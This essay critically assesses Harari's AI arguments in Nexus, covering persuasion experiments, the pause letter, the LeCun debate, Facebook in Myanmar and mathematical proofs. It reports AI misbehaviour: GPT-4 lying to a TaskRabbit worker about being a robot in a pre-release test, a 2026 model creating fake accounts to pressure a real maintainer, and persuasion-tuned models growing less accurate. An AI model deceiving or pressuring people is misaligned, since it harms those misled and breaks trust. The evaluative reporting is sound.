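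In December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in Science that measured how much conversations with language models changed people's political opinions. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale. Training some of the models to choose the replies most likely to persuade people made them up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made models up to 27% more persuasive. When the researchers tuned everything for persuasion, opinions moved by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among people who had initially disagreed with the statement.

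Experiments on real elections found smaller effects, at least in the United States. In a Nature paper published the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues reported an experiment in which about 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot campaigning for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. The pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, similar bots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

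In an experiment that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in May 2025, 900 people debated online against either a person or GPT-4. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, the odds that the opponent would move towards its side were 81% higher than against a human debater. Without those facts, GPT-4 did about as well as a person. Hackenburg's team, however, found that tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

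Giansiracusa was right that GPT-4 could not measure its own effect on people, but this does not protect them if a company or a campaign can measure that effect and train the next model on the results. Companies have also begun to narrow the difference he described between chatbots and advertising. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose which advertisements to show them.

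The experiments fit Harari's account less well than readers might conclude from the numbers, though. He and his co-authors imagined an intelligence that exploits "the weaknesses, biases and addictions of the human mind", but in both the Science and the Nature studies the models persuaded mostly by making many factual claims, some of them false. In Hackenburg's experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The participants had also agreed to sit and talk about politics, which most voters never do with a campaign. However, the models tested are well behind those of late 2026, so the effects may now be larger.

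The essay's one dated forecast was that by 2028 the US presidential race "might no longer be run by humans". Giansiracusa answered "Nope", and expected campaigns to use fancier versions of the data and algorithms that Barack Obama had used in 2008, with people still in charge. The forecast can't be judged yet, because the vote is on 7 November 2028. Taken literally, it will almost certainly prove wrong, since the candidates have to be human and federal law requires every campaign committee to have a treasurer. A looser version, in which software writes most of the messages and decides which voter gets which, is quite plausible, but it is close to what Giansiracusa predicted.

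He agreed with much of the essay. He welcomed the demand that AI, like new medicines, should pass safety checks before release, and found it plausible that AI would flood the culture with commercially successful work. He loved the passage on social media and had never seen the danger to democratic conversation stated so well. But he denied that chatbots were humanity's "most consequential technology", ahead of antibiotics and electricity. He also called continued exponential progress an assumption, since growth that looks exponential often levels off, although AI progress had not done so by December 2026.

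### Advertising, the pause letter and present harms

Giansiracusa's final complaint was that the essay's "interwoven hype" gave free advertising to technology companies that were already too powerful. People who believe a product might end the world will probably also believe it can handle everyday work such as writing reports. Critics were still making this charge in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said his company had no plan for controlling superintelligence. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw this as either a public-relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing before Anthropic's stock-market flotation. The charge is hard to test because the same statement can be read as a blunder or as marketing. It also does not fit Harari well,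 because he and his co-authors wanted to slow the companies down.

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which Harari signed, became public within days of the essay. The letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), called for a six-month halt and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The research it cited included the 2021 paper "Stochastic Parrots", which argued that language models string words together without understanding them and warned of biased output and environmental harm.

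Four of that paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected on 31 March. In a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause”*, published by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, they argued that the harms are already occurring and result from what people and corporations do with automated systems, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

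This criticism was aimed at a letter Harari had signed, and not all of it applies to him. In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), the four authors linked the Future of Life Institute to a vision of enhanced posthumans colonising space and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Harari, however, has said that using AI to "upgrade" humans would be very dangerous.

Bender has developed the argument since then, often with the sociologist Alex Hanna. *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from their 2025 book *The AI Con*, describes a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". In their account, somebody oversells an automated system, other people rely on it, and somebody gets hurt. Bender goes further in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calling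 AI a parlour trick, an ideology and a way to shift accountability. Her example is Albania, whose prime minister announced in September 2025 that a chatbot would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders. She says the officials responsible were shirking their duty to judge. Bender's list of press appearances, *Media*, includes a January 2026 article about Harari's speech at Davos, but in these works she criticises the industry as a whole.

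"Parlour trick" no longer accurately describes systems that prove open conjectures. But Bender's point about accountability doesn't depend on how capable the systems are, and it applies directly to Harari's description of AI as an agent. When he says that the machine decides, she would ask who put it in charge. Their positions are closer in practice than this suggests, since Harari wants to ban legal personhood for AI and could hardly approve of appointing a chatbot to a cabinet.

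Bender and her colleagues also assume, as Narayanan did in accusing Harari of distraction, that fear of catastrophe makes people less concerned about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this assumption in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. AI researchers also worry about both. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% thought that AI-generated falsehoods deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control people. However, the experiments did not measure effects on legislators' time, which is more limited than people's capacity for worry.

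The charge of distraction is especially weak against the essay itself, because Harari and his co-authors warned in it that companies would use the new systems "to gain profit and power" even if this destroyed the foundations of society. Giansiracusa agreed but thought they had framed the problem wrongly by asking whether humanity could align AI with its interests, since he expected chatbots to be well aligned with the profits of the companies that sold them.

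### The debate with Yann LeCun

Harari did not answer Giansiracusa or *Stochastic Parrots* point by point. His fullest public exchange with an AI scientist was a video debate with Yann LeCun in spring 2023, arranged by the French weekly Le Point. LeCun had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and was then Meta's chief AI scientist. He has since left Meta and, according to LeCun and Manyika, in *Learning Abstractions*, is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. At the start of the transcript by Grallet and Pons (2023), *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence*, LeCun made the bolder claim about machine minds. He was sure that machines able to plan would have something equivalent to emotions, whereas Harari thought that they might become far more intelligent than people without feeling anything.

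LeCun introduced the knife comparison that Harari later used at Davos. He said that people can cook or kill with a knife, and that users always determine what algorithms do, because the algorithms adapt to their desires. Harari replied that a knife cannot decide whether to kill someone or save a life in surgery. This was a good answer, because a system that adapts to its users still makes choices they never asked for. The two men went on to dispute whether Facebook's ranking system had done so. But Harari also described a trusted assistant that serves its user well 95% of the time and occasionally steers his politics in a direction chosen by "the people who built and operated it". In that example, those people make the decision, which fits Bender's argument better than Harari's.

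LeCun then compared AI to the printing press, which had divided Europe over religion but had also brought science and democracy. Harari answered that the press also fuelled imperialism and religious war, and that humanity survived its mistakes only because the technology was too weak to destroy it. LeCun did not reply directly. But Harari's example of a fatal mistake was a religious war fought with AI and nuclear bombs. The bombs would cause most of the deaths in such a war, so Harari needed to show that AI makes the war more likely.

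Neither man fully answered the other's argument about the pause. LeCun thought a pause in research would prevent nothing, because research would seem dangerous only to people who imagine a superintelligence seizing power the moment it is switched on. He did want companies to release AI slowly and under public scrutiny, and he complained that governments had been too slow even to tell Facebook what content it should remove. Harari took this slowness as proof that society needs time. But that is an argument for slowing the release of AI, which LeCun already partly supported, whereas the letter asked for a halt to training. Harari also said that democracies normally take decades to understand such changes, in which case a six-month pause would not have helped much.

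Harari had the stronger argument about whether democracies will win. LeCun predicted that countries which use AI to control people will fall behind, as the Ottoman Empire did after restricting printing, and he thought this might happen to China. Harari called this wishful thinking and pointed out that Nazi Germany led the West in rockets and jet aircraft. China has not fallen behind as LeCun thought it might. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. LeCun's argument also doesn't cover the danger that democracies themselves become authoritarian. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

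That July, Erez Firt, who manages a centre for the humanities and AI in Haifa, objected to LeCun's own confidence. His Ynetnews article, *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'*, responded to another debate in which LeCun had taken part and all four speakers were computer scientists. LeCun had told the audience that if intelligent systems were not safe, "we won't build them in the first place". Firt answered that the people who built Chernobyl had also meant it to be safe. He wanted philosophers, lawyers and social scientists to have a say on AI, with computer scientists advising on what the technology can do. Grace and colleagues likewise caution that AI researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical forces that shape AI's future. A historian can therefore reasonably dispute LeCun's account of how democracies react to a new technology, but has no such advantage on what GPT-4 could learn about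 its readers, where Giansiracusa was the better guide.

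## Disputed examples in Nexus

In *Nexus*, published in September 2024, Harari argues that information does more to connect people than to represent the truth. A holy book or a rumour about witches can bind millions of people together whether or not it is accurate. Societies therefore have to balance truth against order, and Harari thinks democracies do this better than dictatorships because their courts, newspapers and scientists can correct mistakes. In every earlier information network, from clay tablets to radio, people created the content and decided what to pass on. He says AI is the first technology that can decide and create by itself, so a society could end up running on choices and stories that no human made.

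In *Is now the most exciting point in human history?*, a review of *Nexus* for The Spectator, the journalist James Ball (2024) joked that on Harari's account a string tying two pieces of glassware together would count as information. The joke is fair, since Harari defines information as whatever creates new realities by connecting points into a network. But his claim about AI depends on cases in which a machine really did decide or create something important, not on this definition, and Ball thought the main case flimsy too.

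### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army burned Rohingya villages and massacred villagers. More than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled to Bangladesh. Facebook users had been calling them dogs and invaders for years. Harari partly blames the company's ranking system, the software that chooses which posts each user sees. Managers had set it to increase engagement, the time and attention people give to the site, and trial and error led it to promote outrage, which worked well. He writes that it could have recommended sermons on compassion but spread hatred instead. He concludes that nonhuman decisions had, for the first time, contributed to a campaign of ethnic cleansing.

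Ball replied that humans at Facebook decided not to change its recommendations or hire enough moderators in places like Myanmar. He added that experts generally give Facebook a smaller role than Harari does.

Harari is right about the moderators. Reuters reported in 2018 that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. It also found that the site's translation tool had turned a Burmese call to kill Muslims into a remark about a rainbow.

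The experts' views are less clear. Marzuki Darusman, who led the UN's fact-finding mission, told reporters in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role". The mission's more careful report that autumn called the role of social media significant and Facebook's response slow and ineffective, but it described the platform as a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate, and called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence. A report by the consultancy BSR, which Facebook commissioned and released in November 2018, likewise described people using the platform to incite violence, and Facebook admitted that it had not done enough. A month earlier, The New York Times had revealed that hundreds of Myanmar military personnel had run a secret propaganda campaign on the site. These accounts mostly concern the people who used Facebook.

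Harari's best support comes from Amnesty International, which concluded in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified the hatred. Amnesty cited an internal company document about a video by Wirathu, a monk notorious for preaching against Muslims. About 70% of the video's views had come from automatic suggestions of what to watch next, so the software did more than store what people posted. However, the document is about one video and dates from after the massacres, and nobody has measured how many killings a different ranking system would have prevented.

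In the book, Harari anticipates the objection about scale, saying that even if the algorithms deserve only 1% of the blame, this would still be the first such campaign for which a nonhuman intelligence was partly at fault. This is a reasonable answer to Ball on the narrow point, but at 1% the case is much less useful as a turning point in history. Harari had also addressed the human decisions in his 2023 debate with LeCun. In the transcript by Grallet and Pons, he says he doesn't think managers ever instructed the system to increase hate. They chose the goal and the software found the means. Ball can accept that and still say the decision that counted was made by the people who saw the results and left the software running. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because in interviews about *Nexus* Harari said that companies should be liable for what their algorithms choose to promote,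 though not for everything their users post.

LeCun answered that Harari's description of Facebook would have been accurate around 2015. He said that maximising engagement had been logical, but users were unhappy with the results, so the company completely changed the ranking. He added that AI was now the solution, because it could find and remove hate speech. But the massacres in Myanmar came two years after the date he gave, and it isn't clear that the redesign worked. In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that provoked discussion among friends and family, and documents leaked in 2021 showed that its own researchers had warned that this rewarded outrage.

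Harari also argued in the exchange that changing an algorithm does not undo the harm it has already done. He said that Donald Trump owed his 2016 victory partly to Facebook's algorithms and that nobody could un-elect him. The general point is sound, but he gave no evidence for his claim about the election. In a 2023 study in Science, researchers working with Meta gave thousands of American users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election and found no significant change in political polarisation. We can infer little from this about Myanmar, where many people used the internet only through Facebook.

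### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, outside testers examined whether the model could act by itself in the world. In one test, it dealt with a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Harari tells the story in *Nexus* and in an essay that circulated as ISPR's *Why we should ban AI that pretends to be human* (2024). In his version, GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it asked a TaskRabbit worker to do it. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 said that it was not and that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. Harari concludes that GPT-4 has the equivalent of a "theory of mind", the ability to work out how things look to somebody else.

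People did much more of the work than Harari's account suggests. According to *The TaskRabbit example*, ARC Evals' own record of the test, staff came up with the plan of hiring a worker and supplied the account, the money and a false name. A researcher operated the web browser for the model. When the model got stuck, the researcher replaced its reasoning with a hint to ask the worker again. The model wrote the job description, picked the worker and composed the messages, including the lie. Before lying, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. Nobody had told it to lie, although it was already using the false name. The attempt failed because the worker's last answer came too late to use.

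Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, reviewed the evidence in June 2023, more than a year before *Nexus* appeared, and argued that GPT-4 had shown far less independence than the press reports implied. The blog post *Modern-day Ghost Stories* cites her on how much humans helped, but then overstates their role by saying that staff directed the step that led to the lie. According to the record, the model took that step unprompted, to check that the worker had done the job.

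So Harari is right that GPT-4 lied, but he is misleading about how far it acted on its own initiative. That matters because he uses the story as evidence of an AI making its own decisions, and at least one careful reader took it that way. In *Out of the loop*, a 2024 review of the book in Australian Book Review, the mathematician and historian of science Robyn Arianrhod listed the lie among Harari's examples of AI deciding for itself and did not mention the help GPT-4 had.

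One lie is weak evidence for Harari's conclusion about theory of mind. The model's training text will have included the complaint that blind people cannot solve CAPTCHAs, so it could produce the excuse without representing what the worker believed. Better evidence existed by the time the book came out. In May 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 and about 1,900 people a set of standard psychological tests. The model did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs and hints, but worse at noticing faux pas. Psychologists dispute whether passing such tests requires a theory of mind, but Harari would have been safer citing these results than the lie to the worker.

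Newer models need less help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that during a test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had created fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer. This is much closer to what Harari described. However, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would hurt real people.

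This makes the claim more likely to be true, but it doesn't make the GPT-4 story better evidence, and readers in 2024 had only the story. An accurate version would have supported Harari's argument quite well. ARC Evals say they let people help when the model got stuck on things that seemed trivial, because they wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. A model that could tell the lie but couldn't operate the browser in 2023 was a good reason to expect trouble within a few years, but Harari presented that trouble as something that had already happened.

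### Can AI create new ideas?

The other half of Harari's claim is that AI can create. Steven Poole, reviewing *Nexus* in The Guardian, objected that nobody had yet seen a chatbot create new ideas. Harari's favourite example does not answer this objection, because it comes from AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016 with a move no expert expected. AlphaGo is not a chatbot, and Go, like chess, has a clear winner. Poole was close to right in 2024, although Google DeepMind had reported in December 2023 that a language model, paired with a program that checked and scored its suggestions, had found new constructions in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics.

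Harari's claim is now wrong. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, so Alpöge could not have changed the wording to prove something easier. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

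The statement refers to "the new ideas in this proof" and expresses hope that mathematicians will explain them, but it does not mention Claude. Alpöge has said that he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. As in the CAPTCHA test, people and a machine shared the work, but here the machine's share included mathematics that nobody had managed to do for more than 160 years. According to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), nobody had yet understood the proof when the certificate came out. Ideas that nobody understands are roughly what Harari means when he calls AI an alien intelligence, though one could argue that they hardly count as ideas. Australian Book Review had complained that his discussion of alien minds left out mathematics, which takes people beyond everyday imagination.

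The proof shows that a language model can contribute something new, but it is little evidence about art, myth and religion, the fields that matter most to Harari's argument. A computer can confirm in a day that a proof is correct, whether or not anyone likes it, but a text becomes a religion only if people believe it, and no program can certify in advance that they will.

The evidence from the arts is mixed. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, especially when the writer was less creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another. This suggests that GPT-4 is good at supplying ideas that are new to the person asking, which is a weaker kind of novelty than inventing a new myth.

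The nearest thing to an AI religion in 2024 was a mock gospel based on an obscene internet meme. It came from Truth Terminal, a chatbot built by the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey. An anonymous person created a cryptocurrency in its honour, the bot posted endorsements of it, and within weeks the coins were worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Harari could cite this as a case where a machine's story moved real money. But Ayrey supervised the bot's posts, a person made the coin, and most buyers probably had no faith in the gospel and were betting that other people would buy.

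### The reviews of *Nexus*

Critics disagreed about which half of *Nexus* was good. Dennis Duncan, in a New York Times review that Tony reproduces in full in *New Book*, found the historical half dizzying, as it jumps from Assyrian tablets to a cholera outbreak to the Holocaust in Romania, and thought its theory of information too vague to be useful. But he called the half about AI a "useful, well-informed primer" and parts of it "wise and bold". Michael Marshall of New Scientist, quoted in The Week, took nearly the opposite view, liking the account of how institutions compiled the Bible but finding nothing new in the fears about AI. They may both be right about the AI half, since a primer doesn't have to be original. The Economist, also quoted in The Week, admired the theory of information that Duncan found vague, calling it "strikingly original".

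Immerwahr (2024), in *Yuval Noah Harari’s Apocalyptic Vision*, attributed the faults to Harari's method, comparing him to Silicon Valley's ideal chatbot, which raids libraries, detects patterns and boils history down to bullet points. *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a review in the American libertarian magazine Reason, gives a good example of what this method leaves out. Harari explains the fall of the Roman Republic by the weakness of its information networks. The review replies that Julius Caesar kept himself popular in Rome during nine years of fighting in Gaul with written accounts of his campaigns, so the networks were strong enough to help a dictator. This is a good objection to Harari's broad explanation, but it doesn't address his narrower claim that Rome could not have run a mass democracy across its whole empire, which the review concedes may be right.

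Reason also accuses Harari of underrating people. It says he leaps from the fact that some Americans believe the QAnon conspiracy theory to the prediction that almost everybody will find AI-made ideologies compelling. Harari does make that leap, but the review's claim that people's beliefs are hard to change looks less certain after the persuasion experiments of 2025. Reason's criticism that Harari tends to assume nobody ever deploys countermeasures is weaker. Duncan's review mentions Harari's discussion of email spam, which Google's filters had largely beaten by 2015. Harari's point was that technology giants can usually build better algorithms when they want to.

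They also disagree about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, in which an AI told only to make paperclips destroys humanity in the process. Reason objects that nobody gives a product a single goal and releases it untested. This objection is sensible for cars but less convincing for social media, since LeCun himself said that Facebook had maximised engagement, measured the effects after deployment and only then corrected them.

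Harari writes in the book that he says little about AI's benefits because the entrepreneurs who build it already bombard the public with rosy predictions. That is a fair reason to focus on AI's dangers, but it doesn't excuse a one-sided account of a particular test. He also hedges. Reason quotes him writing "I've just told a story" at one point and "These are all wild speculations" at another. Such remarks apply to his forecasts, but not to his accounts of Myanmar and GPT-4, which are about things that happened.

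Several reviewers asked what people should do about the dangers Harari describes. Immerwahr's review asks whether such an alarming warning helps people avoid the danger. Reason, which dislikes regulation, found the proposals surprisingly mild, citing a ban on bots that pose as humans and a call for social media platforms to do more to sort truth from falsehood. Harari also wants institutions in which people and computers together check that new algorithms are safe and fair. These proposals are reasonable but modest compared with the threat he describes, and they leave open who would make the companies comply.

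Killian Fox, also writing in The Guardian, complained that the book hardly mentions capitalism. Arianrhod similarly remarked that Harari does not connect AI's problems with neoliberalism. By her account, the book does attack the business model that trades free services for people's data, and it warns that a handful of under-regulated corporations hold the power. But it does not explain why competing companies would keep building systems that harm their users, even when the people in charge can see the harm. Facebook's choice of engagement as a goal and its failure to hire people who could read Burmese would have been good starting points for that explanation.
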